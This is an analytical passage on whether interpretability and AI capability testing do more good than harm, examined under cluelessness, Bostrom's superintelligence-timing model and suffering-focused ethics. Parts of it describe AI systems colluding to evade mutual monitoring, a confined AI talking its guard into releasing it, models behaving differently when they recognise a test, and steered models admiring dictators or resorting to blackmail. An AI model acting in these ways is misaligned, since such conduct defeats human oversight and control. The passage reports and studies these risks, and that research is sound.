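DiGiovanni compares actions by the same permissive rule as Bradley and Steele, so one action is better than another only if it does better with every set of weights. If the paperclip future is worth 0 and the other future is worth 1 (invented values), a takeover is worth between 0.2 and 0.8, depending on the weights. That is better than a certain 0.1 and worse than a certain 0.9, but it can't be compared with a certain 0.5.

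DiGiovanni's main example is work on AI control, which is meant to keep AI systems from doing harm even if their goals conflict with those of their operators. The table shows two of the estimates, which differ only in how good the future would be if relatively benevolent humans controlled it.

| What comes to govern the future | Change in probability | Value, first estimate | Value, second estimate |
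|---|---|---|---|
| AI that has disempowered humans | −0.020 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Relatively benevolent humans | +0.010 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Relatively malevolent humans | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.009 | 0 | 0 |
| **Net effect of the work** | | **+0.0058** | **−0.0122** |

In both columns the work makes an AI takeover two percentage points less likely, but its overall value is positive in one and negative in the other. The work might also raise the probability of a takeover, for instance by making AI companies complacent, and DiGiovanni's range for the change runs from a fall of two points to a rise of one. DiGiovanni admits that the numbers come "out of thin air", since the argument is that nobody has grounds for narrower ranges. Averaging over the ranges would require equally arbitrary weights. And people can't assume that unknown effects cancel out when they don't know which way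 their own biases lean.

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen had drawn a similar conclusion from the same rule in *Maximal cluelessness* (2019), arguing that many of effective altruism's priorities are in tension with reasonable assumptions about how to act under deep uncertainty. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who defend giving priority to the long-term future, think the uncertainty is much narrower. They doubt that, on any reasonable probabilities, efforts to reduce AI risk would save as few as 0.001 lives per $100 in expectation. DiGiovanni replies that they greatly underestimate how often such efforts could backfire.

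#### Why research is not exempt

DiGiovanni argues that research to reduce this ignorance faces the same problem. Suppose there are two reasonable sets of weights. An altruist who does no research will later take a gamble worth +5 under the first set and −3 under the second. One who does the research will instead find and take a safer action worth +1 under both. The safer action is better than doing nothing under both sets, but compared with the gamble it is 4 worse under the first and 4 better under the second, so there is no clear reason to do the research.

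This holds even if the research has no side effects, and real research has many. In the comments on *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026), DiGiovanni adds that any concrete way of building up knowledge or resources may have large unintended effects on which values end up governing the future. Interpretability, for instance, might speed up AI development or reassure people who ought to worry. An impartial altruist who accepts this argument cannot tell whether interpretability or capability testing does more good than harm.

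#### The replies

In August 2026 the EA Forum held an essay competition for critics of the argument and received 76 essays. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that the judges had not significantly changed their minds and withheld a special prize of up to $50,000. DiGiovanni and Mogensen were two of the three judges, so the verdict is fairly weak evidence about who was right.

Elliott Thornley won first prize with an argument that the permissive rule excludes more than it seems to. Suppose one option is worth 100 if some claim is true, a second is worth 100 if it is false, and a third is worth 40 regardless. If the claim's probability could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, neither of the first two always beats the third. But tossing a coin to choose between them has an expected value of 50 whatever the probability is, so nobody should choose the third. Thornley would rule out options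 like the third, which are not the best on any reasonable probability, and choose an option that is uniquely best on at least one such probability. Jesse Clifton, the third judge, objected that being best on one probability is very weak support for an option. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one probability and terrible on another that favours campaigning for a pause.

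Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, rejects the rule because a single dissenting probability can turn a clear preference into no preference. Vinding suggests that actions can be better or worse by degrees, for example according to the midpoints of their ranges. Clifton replied that, under this approach, adding the same background consequences to two actions can reverse their ranking, which is awkward for any measure of which action is better. Vinding thinks the permissive rule has worse implications. Vinding also argues that the case for building knowledge and resources is stronger than the case against, partly because they would help people act on considerations nobody has thought of yet. This seems a good reason to lean towards research in general, but it doesn't address DiGiovanni's worry about side effects in a particular field.

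Buhler (2026), in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, looks for the point at which comparison becomes impossible. Most people who think human extinction would be bad can see that they shouldn't press a button certain to cause it. The case for stopping a superintelligent AI from trying to kill everyone is slightly less clear, since humanity might survive the attempt and learn from it. The case for persuading the US government to take nuclear risks more seriously is much less clear. Buhler can't say at which point in this series people should start to suspend judgment, and argues that DiGiovanni needs a better reason for thinking they should do so in every real decision.

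Others try to make the ignorance manageable or to set it aside. *Unawareness as a computational constraint* (West, 2026) treats it as a lack of time to work out what known facts imply, so people can estimate it and reduce it by thinking longer. That may be true of some of the ignorance, but people also lack many of the facts. In *A case for ignoring unawareness* (2026), Toby Crisford considers the pragmatic reply that if the argument leaves no good reason to choose anything, people may as well act as if it were wrong. DiGiovanni answers that people still have other reasons to act, such as honesty and compassion.

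In the other second-prize essay, the pseudonymous Impartial Partially proposes judging an action by its effects on particular people, leaving out anyone for whom we can't tell whether it is better or worse. One action is then preferable to another if it is better for at least one of the remaining people and worse for none of them. DiGiovanni found this promising but doubted that it would settle much, because most actions seem to help some people in the far future and harm others.

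These doubts matter much less to someone with local goals. DiGiovanni accepts that people can usually judge their effects on such goals well enough to act. A hospital can learn from a good test whether a new model could help criminals break into its network next month, whatever effect the test has on the far future.

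## Whether faster AI is a cost if only people alive now count

If interpretability or capability testing speeds up AI, someone who counts only people alive now has a reason to reject the usual assumption that this would be bad. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a much more capable AI might help to cure, so every month of delay could lead to more deaths.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out how much risk would be worth taking to avoid that delay. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people, though he deliberately leaves the term loose. He thinks building it is more like risky surgery for a heart condition that would otherwise kill the patient than like Russian roulette, the comparison critics often make.

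Bostrom considers only the interests of existing people and leaves the impersonal view for later work. He also sets aside stranger questions, such as whether digital minds matter morally. In the online comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not endorse this perspective all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, which makes its implications worth knowing.

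### Forty years or 1,400

Life expectancy at birth is about 73 worldwide, and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom gives the average person another 40 years without superintelligence. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, which is around 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live about 1,400 more years on average. Suppose the only alternatives are to launch superintelligence now, with probability p of killing everyone at once, or never to launch it. Launching raises life expectancy if:

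(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever p is below about 97%. But the threshold depends heavily on how many years superintelligence would add to people's lives. If it would add only 20, (1 − p) × 60 has to exceed 40, and the threshold drops to 33%. The threshold also drops if people care less about distant years than about near ones. With a discount rate of 3% a year, under Bostrom's formulas, it is about 44%.

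### How long to wait

Developers can also launch later. In Bostrom's basic timing model, 2.5% of people die each year before the launch, and safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed fraction each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but more people die before it. The table gives the best delay when safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

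| Assumption | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Discount rate of 3% a year | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life is twice as good after launch | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| People are averse to risk | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting future years favors a longer delay, because most of the benefit would come centuries later, while a catastrophe would kill people at launch. If life would be much better after launch, people lose more by waiting. Risk aversion here means that ten extra years matter more to someone who would otherwise live 30 years than to someone who would otherwise live 1,390, so people are less willing to risk the years they already have. Even so, risk-averse people who start with a 50% risk of catastrophe would launch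 once it had fallen to about 21%.

The speed of safety work makes a bigger difference. If safety work halves the risk every year, someone facing a 50% risk should wait about four years. If it cuts the risk by only 1% a year, then in the basic model the same person should launch immediately, because waiting achieves little. But with a 3% discount rate, they should wait 29 years. So anyone who expects slow progress gets little guidance from the model until they decide how much they care about the distant future.

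Bostrom then lets the speed of safety progress vary. Before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, researchers can study only weaker systems. He expects a burst of progress once they can study AGI itself. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that.

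In one scenario, AGI is five years away, safety work cuts the risk by 5% a year until then, and an immediate launch would carry a 20% risk. The best pause after AGI arrives is about nine months. If people could also choose when it arrives, the best strategy, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", would be to have it at once and then pause for about 16 months before deploying it.

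The second half of that strategy, the pause, is harder to carry out than the first. Bostrom notes that the leading company is only a few months ahead, which limits how long it could pause alone. Pauses imposed by governments could push development towards the military or less scrupulous companies, or turn into permanent bans. If nobody is going to pause, reaching AGI sooner mostly means launching it with less safety work done. Interpretability and testing would also probably help most during the pause, since the burst of progress comes from examining the finished system.

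### A rule for waiting a little longer

The basic trade-off is simple enough to work out by hand. Let m be annual mortality, p the current risk of catastrophe, and r the fraction by which safety work cuts that risk each year. Waiting one more month has two effects:

- The launch becomes safer by r × p / 12.
- A fraction m / 12 of people die before it. They lose a long life only if the launch would have succeeded, so the cost is m × (1 − p) / 12.

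Waiting therefore helps when:

r × p > m × (1 − p)

This leaves out the value of the month itself, which is tiny compared with 1,400 years. The rule is equivalent to waiting while p is above m / (m + r).

With m = 2.5% and r = 10%, the balance is at p = 20%. If the risk is 5%, a year's wait makes the launch safer by about 0.5 percentage points but costs about 2.4 points in people who miss it, so it is better to launch. If the risk is 50%, a year's wait gains 5 points and costs 1.25, so it is better to wait. The balance also moves with the speed of safety work:

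| Yearly cut in risk | Balance by the simple rule | Balance by Bostrom's exact formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33% | 32% |
| 10% | 20% | 19% |
| 50% | 5% | 3% |

The rule needs adjusting if superintelligence would extend lives only modestly. If it would add only 20 years, the exact formula gives a balance of about 6% when r is 10%. The case for hurrying depends a good deal on whether AI would extend lives enormously, and whether it would do so for everyone.

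On the impersonal view, deaths during the wait are still bad, but they hardly affect the decision, because nearly all the people who count are not yet born. The main danger in waiting is that something else destroys humanity first. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder that compares this danger with the risk from the launch. If other causes have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and that figure replaces mortality in the rule, launching and waiting balance at a launch risk of about 1% when r is 10%.

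If the risk is 10%, people who count only those now alive should want to launch, while people who hold the impersonal view should want to wait. If it is 40%, both should want to wait. The two groups also disagree about which catastrophes are worst. In Bostrom's model, a 50% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of half of humanity. On the impersonal view, the first is far worse because survivors of the second could rebuild.

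### Research that brings AI forward by a month

Suppose an interpretability project brings superintelligence forward by a month, so other researchers lose a month of safety work, but its findings also lower the risk. By the same reasoning, the project is good overall if it lowers p by more than:

[r × p − m × (1 − p)] / 12

The table gives the reduction needed, in percentage points, when r is 10%.

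| Current risk | Only existing people count (m = 2.5%) | Impersonal view (0.1% in place of m) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.16 | 0.03 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.41 |

The negative number means that someone who counts only existing people would welcome the project even if it made AI slightly more dangerous. For them, capability spillover changes from a benefit to a harm once the risk exceeds about 20%. At a 50% risk, they have nearly as much reason to worry about spillover as someone who holds the impersonal view.

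The reductions needed are small, though. A project that lowered the risk by half a percentage point would offset the lost month in every cell of the table. The required reduction grows roughly in proportion to the speed-up, and whether real projects speed up AI by days or by months is an empirical question.

The timing of the lost month also matters. In Bostrom's phased scenarios, a month of work just after AGI arrives cuts a 20% risk by almost two percentage points, while a month of work before then cuts it by less than 0.2 points. Speeding up AI now could therefore be good even on the impersonal view, if developers used the month they gained to lengthen their pause after AGI arrives. For someone who expects them to skip the pause, the month is lost.

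### When safer technology invites more risk

Binder concluded that published safety research could make a catastrophe more likely. The leaders of a company or country may care mainly about their own survival, or that of their own people. They will then accept a much higher risk than humanity should, perhaps 20% instead of 1%. Safety research could reduce the risk to a level they would accept but that is still too high for everyone else.

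Suppose the risk is 25% and falling by 10% a year, and a published finding cuts it to 15% immediately. A self-interested developer who is willing to launch once the risk is down to 20% now launches. Without the finding, and if nothing else had changed, the developer would have launched about two years later at a risk of 20%, so the finding still helped. But suppose there was a 40% chance that governments would have stepped in during those two years and made every developer wait until the risk was 1%. Then the expected risk without the finding would have been 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 1% = 12.4%, which is lower than 15%. In this example, the finding raises the risk only if the chance of such a rule was higher than about one in four.

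This is a reason to be cautious about publishing safety methods when regulation is a serious prospect. The reason is much weaker if developers would launch early anyway.

### What safety tests add

Bostrom also models tests like those evaluators might run before a launch. In the model, nobody knows how dangerous AGI is when it arrives. The risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Safety work then reduces the risk, and developers run a test each time it has fallen by another fifth. A system's chance of failing a test equals its risk, so a system with a 20% risk fails 20% of the time. A test like this can tell a very dangerous system from a fairly safe one, but is poor at telling a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

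If AGI is available at the start, the average risk is 50%, and safety work reduces it to 40% by the first test. Passing that test lowers the estimated risk to about 24%, and failing raises it to about 64%. After each test, the developers revise their estimate and decide whether to launch or keep working.

Bostrom compares this with choosing a fixed launch date and running no tests, in eight scenarios that differ in how soon AGI arrives and how fast safety work goes. Testing improves the expected outcome for existing people in all eight, by 0.06% to 3.6%. The gains are small partly because he assumes infrequent, fairly crude tests and leaves out how the results could help later safety work. Like Good's theorem, his model assumes that the developers act on what they learn.

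Testing lowers the average risk at launch in four scenarios, leaves it unchanged in two and raises it in two. The largest rise is from 15.4% to 16.9%, in a scenario where testing also makes the average launch about two years earlier. Developers launch sooner because passing results make them more confident, and existing people gain more from the earlier launch than they lose from the extra risk.

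Someone who holds the impersonal view would probably regret the tests in that scenario, because an extra 1.5 points of extinction risk matters far more to them than two years of delay. They are in the same position as the outsider who has no say in whether a developer releases its model.

### Other ways of counting people

The best launch date differs among people alive now. With r at 10%, someone with a 10% chance of dying this year should want a launch once the risk is below 50%, while a healthy 20-year-old should want to wait until it is 1% or less. Bostrom expects people who are old, sick, poor or miserable to do better from an early launch, since they have less to lose or less time to wait. Giving extra weight to people who are worse off therefore favours an earlier launch.

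Bostrom rejects the view that people who have lived 70 years have had a full life, so more years would add little. That view would favour longer delays, because the young would have most at stake. One of his reasons is that old people themselves seem to reject it. When researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of their next year of life they would trade for excellent health, over two-thirds would part with a month or less.

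Other person-affecting views count some people who don't exist yet, such as everyone who will be born whatever we do. Including them adds mostly young people, who have more time to wait, so it favours somewhat longer delays. But these people are hard to identify, because changing the pace of AI would soon affect who meets whom and which children they have.

On another version, everyone who will exist matters, but failing to create someone wrongs nobody. People who hold this view need not object to extinction on behalf of later generations, but they should still worry about value lock-in, which could harm the people who do come to exist. On the asymmetric views that MichaelStJules described, the risk of creating miserable people could be a reason to delay superintelligence, even if superintelligence would save many lives now.

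Even if only existing people count, their wishes about what happens after they die can count too. Many presumably want their grandchildren to have children and humanity to continue. Even a moderate wish of this kind changes the best launch date. In Bostrom's basic model, with an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, existing people's life expectancy is highest if the launch comes after 9.4 years, when the risk is about 19%. They can then expect about 910 more years. Waiting 20 years instead lowers the risk to about 6% but takes just under 100 years off their life expectancy. People willing to give up a tenth of their expected lifespan for humanity's sake should therefore wait about twice as long.

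### Objections to the timing model

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's focus on existing people acts as a "deniability clause". Critics who find the conclusions reckless can be told that these follow from only one perspective, but policymakers may still take them as advice. Häggström holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this analysis first and leaving the impersonal one for a future that may never come.

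Bostrom warns that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy. In the online discussion he accepted that people might well quote the paper misleadingly. The warning is fair, but a reader who remembers only the surgery comparison and "swift to harbor" will take the paper as a policy recommendation.

Häggström also objects that the calculation leaves out what people want. He doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1% chance that everyone dies in exchange for a thousand-year life. He thinks developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a risk, and points out that Bostrom never mentions consent.

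Jan Kulveit made a similar point about people's wishes in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch, but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one. He agreed that a wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis. He also argued that studying the consequences of a choice doesn't settle who should make it. That is true, but it doesn't answer Häggström's demand for consent.

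Another commenter argued that if earlier generations had reasoned the same way, they would have gambled humanity's future on slim chances of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments already act more as if they want to benefit their existing citizens than as if all possible future people count equally. For example, they spend far more on services for people now alive than on managing nuclear waste. The commenter replied that people can care less about future generations without being indifferent to human extinction. This seems right, and the 20-year example suggests that a fairly modest concern is enough to matter.

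People could also live much longer without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would make longer delays worthwhile. If medicine cut annual mortality from 2.5% to 0.25%, the balance with r at 10% would fall from 20% to about 2.4%, close to the figure for the impersonal view. He models a drop in mortality but doesn't estimate how likely one is, so his results are little help in deciding whether to wait for one.

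Even without such progress, the person-affecting view doesn't always favour speed. One commenter, who puts the risk of AI ruin well above 50%, noted that Bostrom's analysis supports a pause of several years under a wide range of assumptions.

Bostrom's model compares long life, ordinary life and death, with no outcome worse than death. The commenter cousin_it objected that AI could also leave large numbers of people in inescapable servitude, perhaps because a powerful few had aligned it to themselves. If the bad outcome were as bad as 1,400 years of good life are good, the original 97% threshold would fall to about 49%, even for someone who counts only people now alive.

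## How the two kinds of research look if preventing suffering comes first

Bostrom's timing model leaves out fates worse than death, which people with the suffering-focused view worry about most. They call the worst possibilities s-risks (suffering risks), which are events that would cause suffering on a cosmic scale.

People who hold this view have reasons both for and against wanting humans to keep control of AI. A human civilisation spread over many galaxies would probably contain some suffering, whereas an empty universe would contain none. The amount could be enormous if people treated digital minds the way they now treat farm animals. But losing control of AI probably wouldn't leave the universe empty. A powerful AI with other goals would have reason to spread through space and gather resources, and it might create suffering minds wherever they were useful to it. Several such AIs might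 also fight or threaten one another, which could be even worse.

### Work that serves both camps

Lukas Gloor, who has worked on s-risks for years, compared these futures in 2018. He divided ethical views by what they recommend in practice. Downside-focused views mainly recommend making bad outcomes less likely, and upside-focused views mainly recommend bringing about very good ones. Which group a person falls into depends on facts as well as values, because someone who counts happiness and suffering equally would become downside-focused if the future looked bleak enough. As a rough guide, he put the dividing line where preventing extreme suffering matters about 100, or perhaps 1,000, times as much as creating the greatest happiness.

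Suppose there is a 10% chance that life continues on Earth much as it is now, and a 10% chance that space colonisation fills galaxies with misery. Making the second outcome one percentage point less likely would prevent far more suffering than turning life on Earth into a paradise. So Gloor concluded that preventing pandemics or nuclear war, a priority for many upside-focused people, achieves little by downside-focused values and may even be slightly bad, since it makes space colonisation more likely. He still thought downside-focused people should never try to increase the risk of extinction, because people with different values gain more by cooperating.

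Unlike a nuclear war, which would set technology back, superintelligent AI would drive it forward, so both camps have reason to stop a badly designed AI of this kind. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, had already called preventing s-risks a common interest of many value systems. Gloor's 2018 list of work that both camps should like included AI policy that prevents arms races, international cooperation, and AI safety research that pays attention to the worst possible failures. He expected alignment work to be strongly good for downside-focused views if researchers took those failures seriously, and roughly neutral or slightly good if they ignored them.

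By 2023 Gloor was stressing how hard it is to tell whether a little more alignment work raises or lowers s-risks, since it makes some more likely and others less. AI companies would also try to align their models even if altruists stopped helping. He inferred that the effect, whether good or bad, is probably smaller than that of work aimed directly at s-risks, so a community could fund both kinds of work and still reduce s-risks overall. This is a sensible plan for a community, but it doesn't show that each project is good across ethical views, so a donor who funds only interpretability still has to ask whether interpretability is.

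That donor can take some encouragement from Gloor's 2023 argument. Nobody can forecast the far future in detail, but an AI that keeps its goals will pursue them in many circumstances, so shaping those goals early may have lasting effects. Shaping them mostly requires understanding how the AI works inside, and Gloor thought alignment researchers were best placed to do it.

He was less impressed by the argument for keeping options open. He thought that if thoughtful, compassionate people end up in charge and are willing to change course, they will avoid most of the terrible futures anyway. He expected most suffering to come from futures in which such people lose control of events. On this view, research that merely helps humanity survive until it can think harder about ethics has little value, much less than research that reveals a dangerous goal while developers can still change it.

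### Almost getting it right

Brian Tomasik's essay on near misses, on the website Reducing Suffering, argues that an AI that has almost learned to care about people could be much worse than one whose only goal is to make paperclips, because only the first has a reason to fill the universe with anything like people. If its builders ask for as many happy creatures as possible but its notion of a happy mind is slightly wrong, it might create vast populations with severe depression or schizophrenia. In a more extreme case, an error reverses its goal, and it works towards everything people dread.

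Tomasik uses a deliberately crude calculation to show why this especially worries suffering-focused people. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could contain. An AI that cares about suffering can then remove at most that millionth. If a sign error would make the AI produce the maximum suffering instead, a greater than one-in-a-million chance of that error outweighs all the suffering the AI could prevent. Someone who wants to create happiness has much less to fear from an error that only removes happiness, because there is little to lose compared with what could exist.

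Because of the same worry, Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, argues that designers should keep early AI systems far from any design that could produce a fate worse than death. A system with a complete description of what people value also has enough information to identify what they would hate most. A fault could make that outcome the system's goal, or another AI could threaten to bring it about. Adding a harmless decoy to the goal, such as a terror of one particular string of characters on paper, wouldn't work, because the AI would have reason to delete the decoy when it built its successor. Yudkowsky prefers systems that do limited tasks and never try to represent human values in full.

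If near misses are the only concern, more alignment research first makes things worse and then better. With none, the AI isn't aimed anywhere near human values, and with perfect research it hits the target. Nobody knows which side of the peak current work is on. An invented example shows what the answer depends on. Let an AI with unrelated goals cause 30 units of suffering, a human-controlled future 10, and a near miss S. Suppose a research programme makes the AI with unrelated goals ten percentage points less likely, and that nine of those points go to human control and one to a near miss. The expected change in suffering is:

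0.09 × 10 + 0.01 × S − 0.10 × 30 = 0.01 × S − 2.1

The programme reduces suffering as long as S is below 210, seven times as bad as the AI with unrelated goals. Someone who thinks a near miss could be thousands of times as bad will oppose the programme unless near misses are much rarer than assumed here.

Tomasik isn't sure that near misses are worse overall. An AI with slightly distorted human values might still avoid the most extreme agony, while a paperclip maximiser's goals would not rule out running simulations full of it. A distorted idea of sentience might also lead an AI to create fewer sentient beings.

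There is some evidence that a small change can turn a helpful model into a malicious one. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* describes research, some of it by the centre's own staff, in which models fine-tuned on narrow examples of bad behaviour often became malicious in general. The centre, which works on preventing s-risks, regards malicious characters as an especially worrying kind of alignment failure. Interpretability tools can produce a similar change directly. ZME Science's *Anthropic says it's vaccinating its AI with evil data* describes how researchers found a pattern of activity for "evil" in a model and added it, after which the chatbot suggested unethical acts and expressed admiration for dictators. Subtracting the same pattern can suppress the trait, so a sign error could strengthen the trait that researchers meant to suppress. But a chatbot with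 a malicious character is still a long way from an AI that maximises suffering across galaxies.

Interpretability could make a near miss either more or less likely. Better tools could help developers give a model a fuller set of human values, which is what Yudkowsky warns against. But a language model already learns much about what people love and dread from its training text, even if no one looks inside it. The same tools could also show that a goal had come out slightly wrong, and an error as large as a reversed sign would probably be among the easier ones to find. The near-miss argument therefore seems a fairly weak objection to interpretability, and a better one to using it to write a complete moral code into a powerful system. It has little bearing on capability tests, which don't give a model any values.

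### Promises that others can check

Interpretability might also change how AI systems deal with one another. Many conflicts happen because neither side can make a believable promise. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that one believable conditional promise solves the problem. If one player is bound to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, and so will cooperate.

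Software could make such promises by letting others read its code. In an open-source game, each player submits a program that receives the other player's program before it acts. In the earliest solutions, a program cooperated only with exact copies of itself, so cooperation failed if the two differed by a single character. Reading more varied programs is hard. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which code analysis was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. Language models are better suited to the task, and in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) they wrote programs that examined the opponent's code and adapted to it.

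A neural network is harder to read than ordinary code, but good interpretability would remove much of that difficulty. Two AI systems could then check each other's intentions, which might let them avoid a war that neither wanted.

Some of this cooperation could harm people. Suppose a company has two AI systems watch each other, and each would gain by reporting the other's misconduct. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means keeping quiet. If the systems can read each other, they may be able to guarantee that both keep quiet. A confined AI could also persuade its guard to release it more easily if the guard had a tool that showed the AI was telling the truth, even if releasing it was a bad idea.

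### Threats that others can check

An AI's threats are also more believable when others can read its internals. Suppose an attacker demands 40 and threatens damage that would cost the victim 100 and the attacker 10. Normally the victim can refuse, because the attacker would then only lose by carrying out the threat. But if the attacker is an AI and the victim can see that it is bound to carry out the threat, paying 40 is better than losing 100. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of ransomware, which works better when the hacker can guarantee to restore the victim's data after payment.

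The victim can use the same technology. If an attacker can see that the victim is bound never to pay, the attacker can only lose 10 by making the threat, and so has no reason to make it. The danger comes when both sides bind themselves before either has read the other. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If it takes time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand and discover too late that the demands are incompatible. This is especially bad on the suffering-focused view, because an AI that cares about suffering gives its enemies a reason to threaten to cause suffering.

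One proposed remedy is a surrogate goal. An AI makes its successor care about something new, ideally something harmless, slightly more than about its original goal. An enemy will then threaten the harmless thing instead. The successor makes the same concessions as it otherwise would, so it is no easier to exploit, but failed bargaining does much less damage. Surrogate goals are a type of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were.

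Interpretability could help with this remedy, because the enemy has to believe that the new goal is real. DiGiovanni suggests that verifying the change of goal directly might be enough. That might avoid the harder task of proving how the AI would have behaved in other circumstances. Surrogate goals may work only if an AI adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments, so interpretability tools that arrived late would be less useful.

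Theory shows that readability can help or hurt. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites earlier work showing that when agents can simulate each other, cooperation can emerge if distrust is the only obstacle, but new threats can also leave them worse off. Nobody has good evidence about which effect would be stronger among advanced AIs. These AIs may also find other ways to make commitments, such as handing a task to simpler software whose instructions anyone can audit, and then human research on interpretability would matter less either way. I expect tools that only a model's overseers can use to carry less risk of new threats than tools that let rival AIs inspect one another, but overseers may want to show the results to others for the same reasons that AIs would.

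### Tests for spite and rash commitments

Most dangerous-capability evaluations don't test whether a model would make threats or enjoy carrying them out. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton propose such tests. They call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake. A destructive conflict seems less bad to a spiteful agent, which counts the other side's losses as a gain.

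Training could unintentionally produce spite. If developers keep whichever agent scores highest relative to its rivals, an agent can succeed by harming them as well as by doing better itself. Selecting agents by their absolute scores would remove that pressure. A model might also learn vengefulness from human examples, or become spiteful because a reputation for spite makes others give in.

A good test must distinguish spite from reasonable punishment, since an AI that never retaliates is easy to exploit. Behaviour alone may not show the difference, so Macé and colleagues suggest using alignment tools to examine the reasoning behind a punishment. They also note that the work could backfire, because rivals might offer worse deals to a well-meaning AI that they believe is less spiteful. They expect this effect to be small, partly because rivals may not know how spiteful the AI is. Overall,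 they judge that reducing spite is "moderately more likely to be net-positive than net-negative".

That is a modest endorsement from specialists, and there is still little evidence. In 2025 the Center on Long-Term Risk studied whether training models on zero-sum games makes them spiteful, but it did not publish the results that year. Its *Summer Update 2026* mentions a brief report on its first tests of whether models make commitments that unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements. DiGiovanni wants these tests to focus on clear mistakes in reasoning, because broader attempts to change how models bargain could have large unintended effects.

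Tests for spite have the usual limits. Anthropic warns that when researchers deliberately search for bad behaviour, the rates they find are only rough guides, and that a model may act differently if it recognises a test. If preventing suffering comes first, these tests are still easier to justify than tests of hacking or weapons skills, because they look for one of the traits that could make a future worse than an empty one. People who hold the other families of values have little reason to object to tests for spite.

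### When the model may be a victim

If some AI systems can suffer, they may be victims as well as potential sources of harm, and there could eventually be a great many of them. Gloor argued in 2018 that, for this reason, even a 5% chance that digital minds can be sentient would weigh heavily.

It is hard to find out whether a language model suffers by asking it. The model learns from text in which people describe their feelings, and developers then train it in how to talk about itself, so it could claim or deny suffering whether or not it suffers. Interpretability offers a partial check. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the internal pattern for a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 named the right concept about 20% of the time.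 So a model's reports about itself sometimes depend on its internal state, but the model usually failed this test, and a system could pass it without feeling anything.

Sofroniew and colleagues found emotion vectors, but nobody knows whether the "desperate" vector comes with any distress. To look for the internal processes that matter, researchers would first need a theory of consciousness that identifies them, and no such theory is generally accepted. Interpretability can provide evidence for the debate over consciousness but can't settle it alone.

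Developers could use the tools that might reveal suffering to hide it. A developer who finds a pattern linked to distress could change the conditions that cause the distress, or could just train the model to stop mentioning it. Steering might make a model calm and compliant without making it better off. Some experiments could also do harm. If the "desperate" vector does involve suffering, researchers inflict that suffering when they turn the vector up to see whether the model resorts to blackmail. Capability testing raises a similar worry when evaluators put a model through thousands of stressful scenarios.

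Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims conclude in *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (2025) that there is a moderately strong one. Many safety measures, including confinement, deception, surveillance and alteration, would raise serious ethical questions if people applied them to humans or animals. Reading a model's activations resembles surveillance, steering the model resembles alteration, and a test that works only if the model mistakes it for real use involves deception. Long, Sebo and Sims want researchers to look for measures that serve both safety and welfare, and to prepare for cases in which the two conflict. They don't conclude that developers should give up on safety.

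Interpretability could plausibly serve both safety and the welfare of AI models, since developers who understand a model better may need to confine it less. But it can prevent suffering only if people care about what it finds. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* argues that aligning powerful AI with society's present values would risk preserving their flaws, perhaps permanently. The companies that can look inside advanced models also earn money by running them, so acting on evidence that a model suffers would be expensive for them.

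## Whether precise control over models lets their owners fix values for good

A company that could set a model's values exactly could also choose whose values to put in. Some people fear that interpretability will give this power to whoever owns the most advanced AI, and that a company, a government or a small group will use it to make its own aims permanent.

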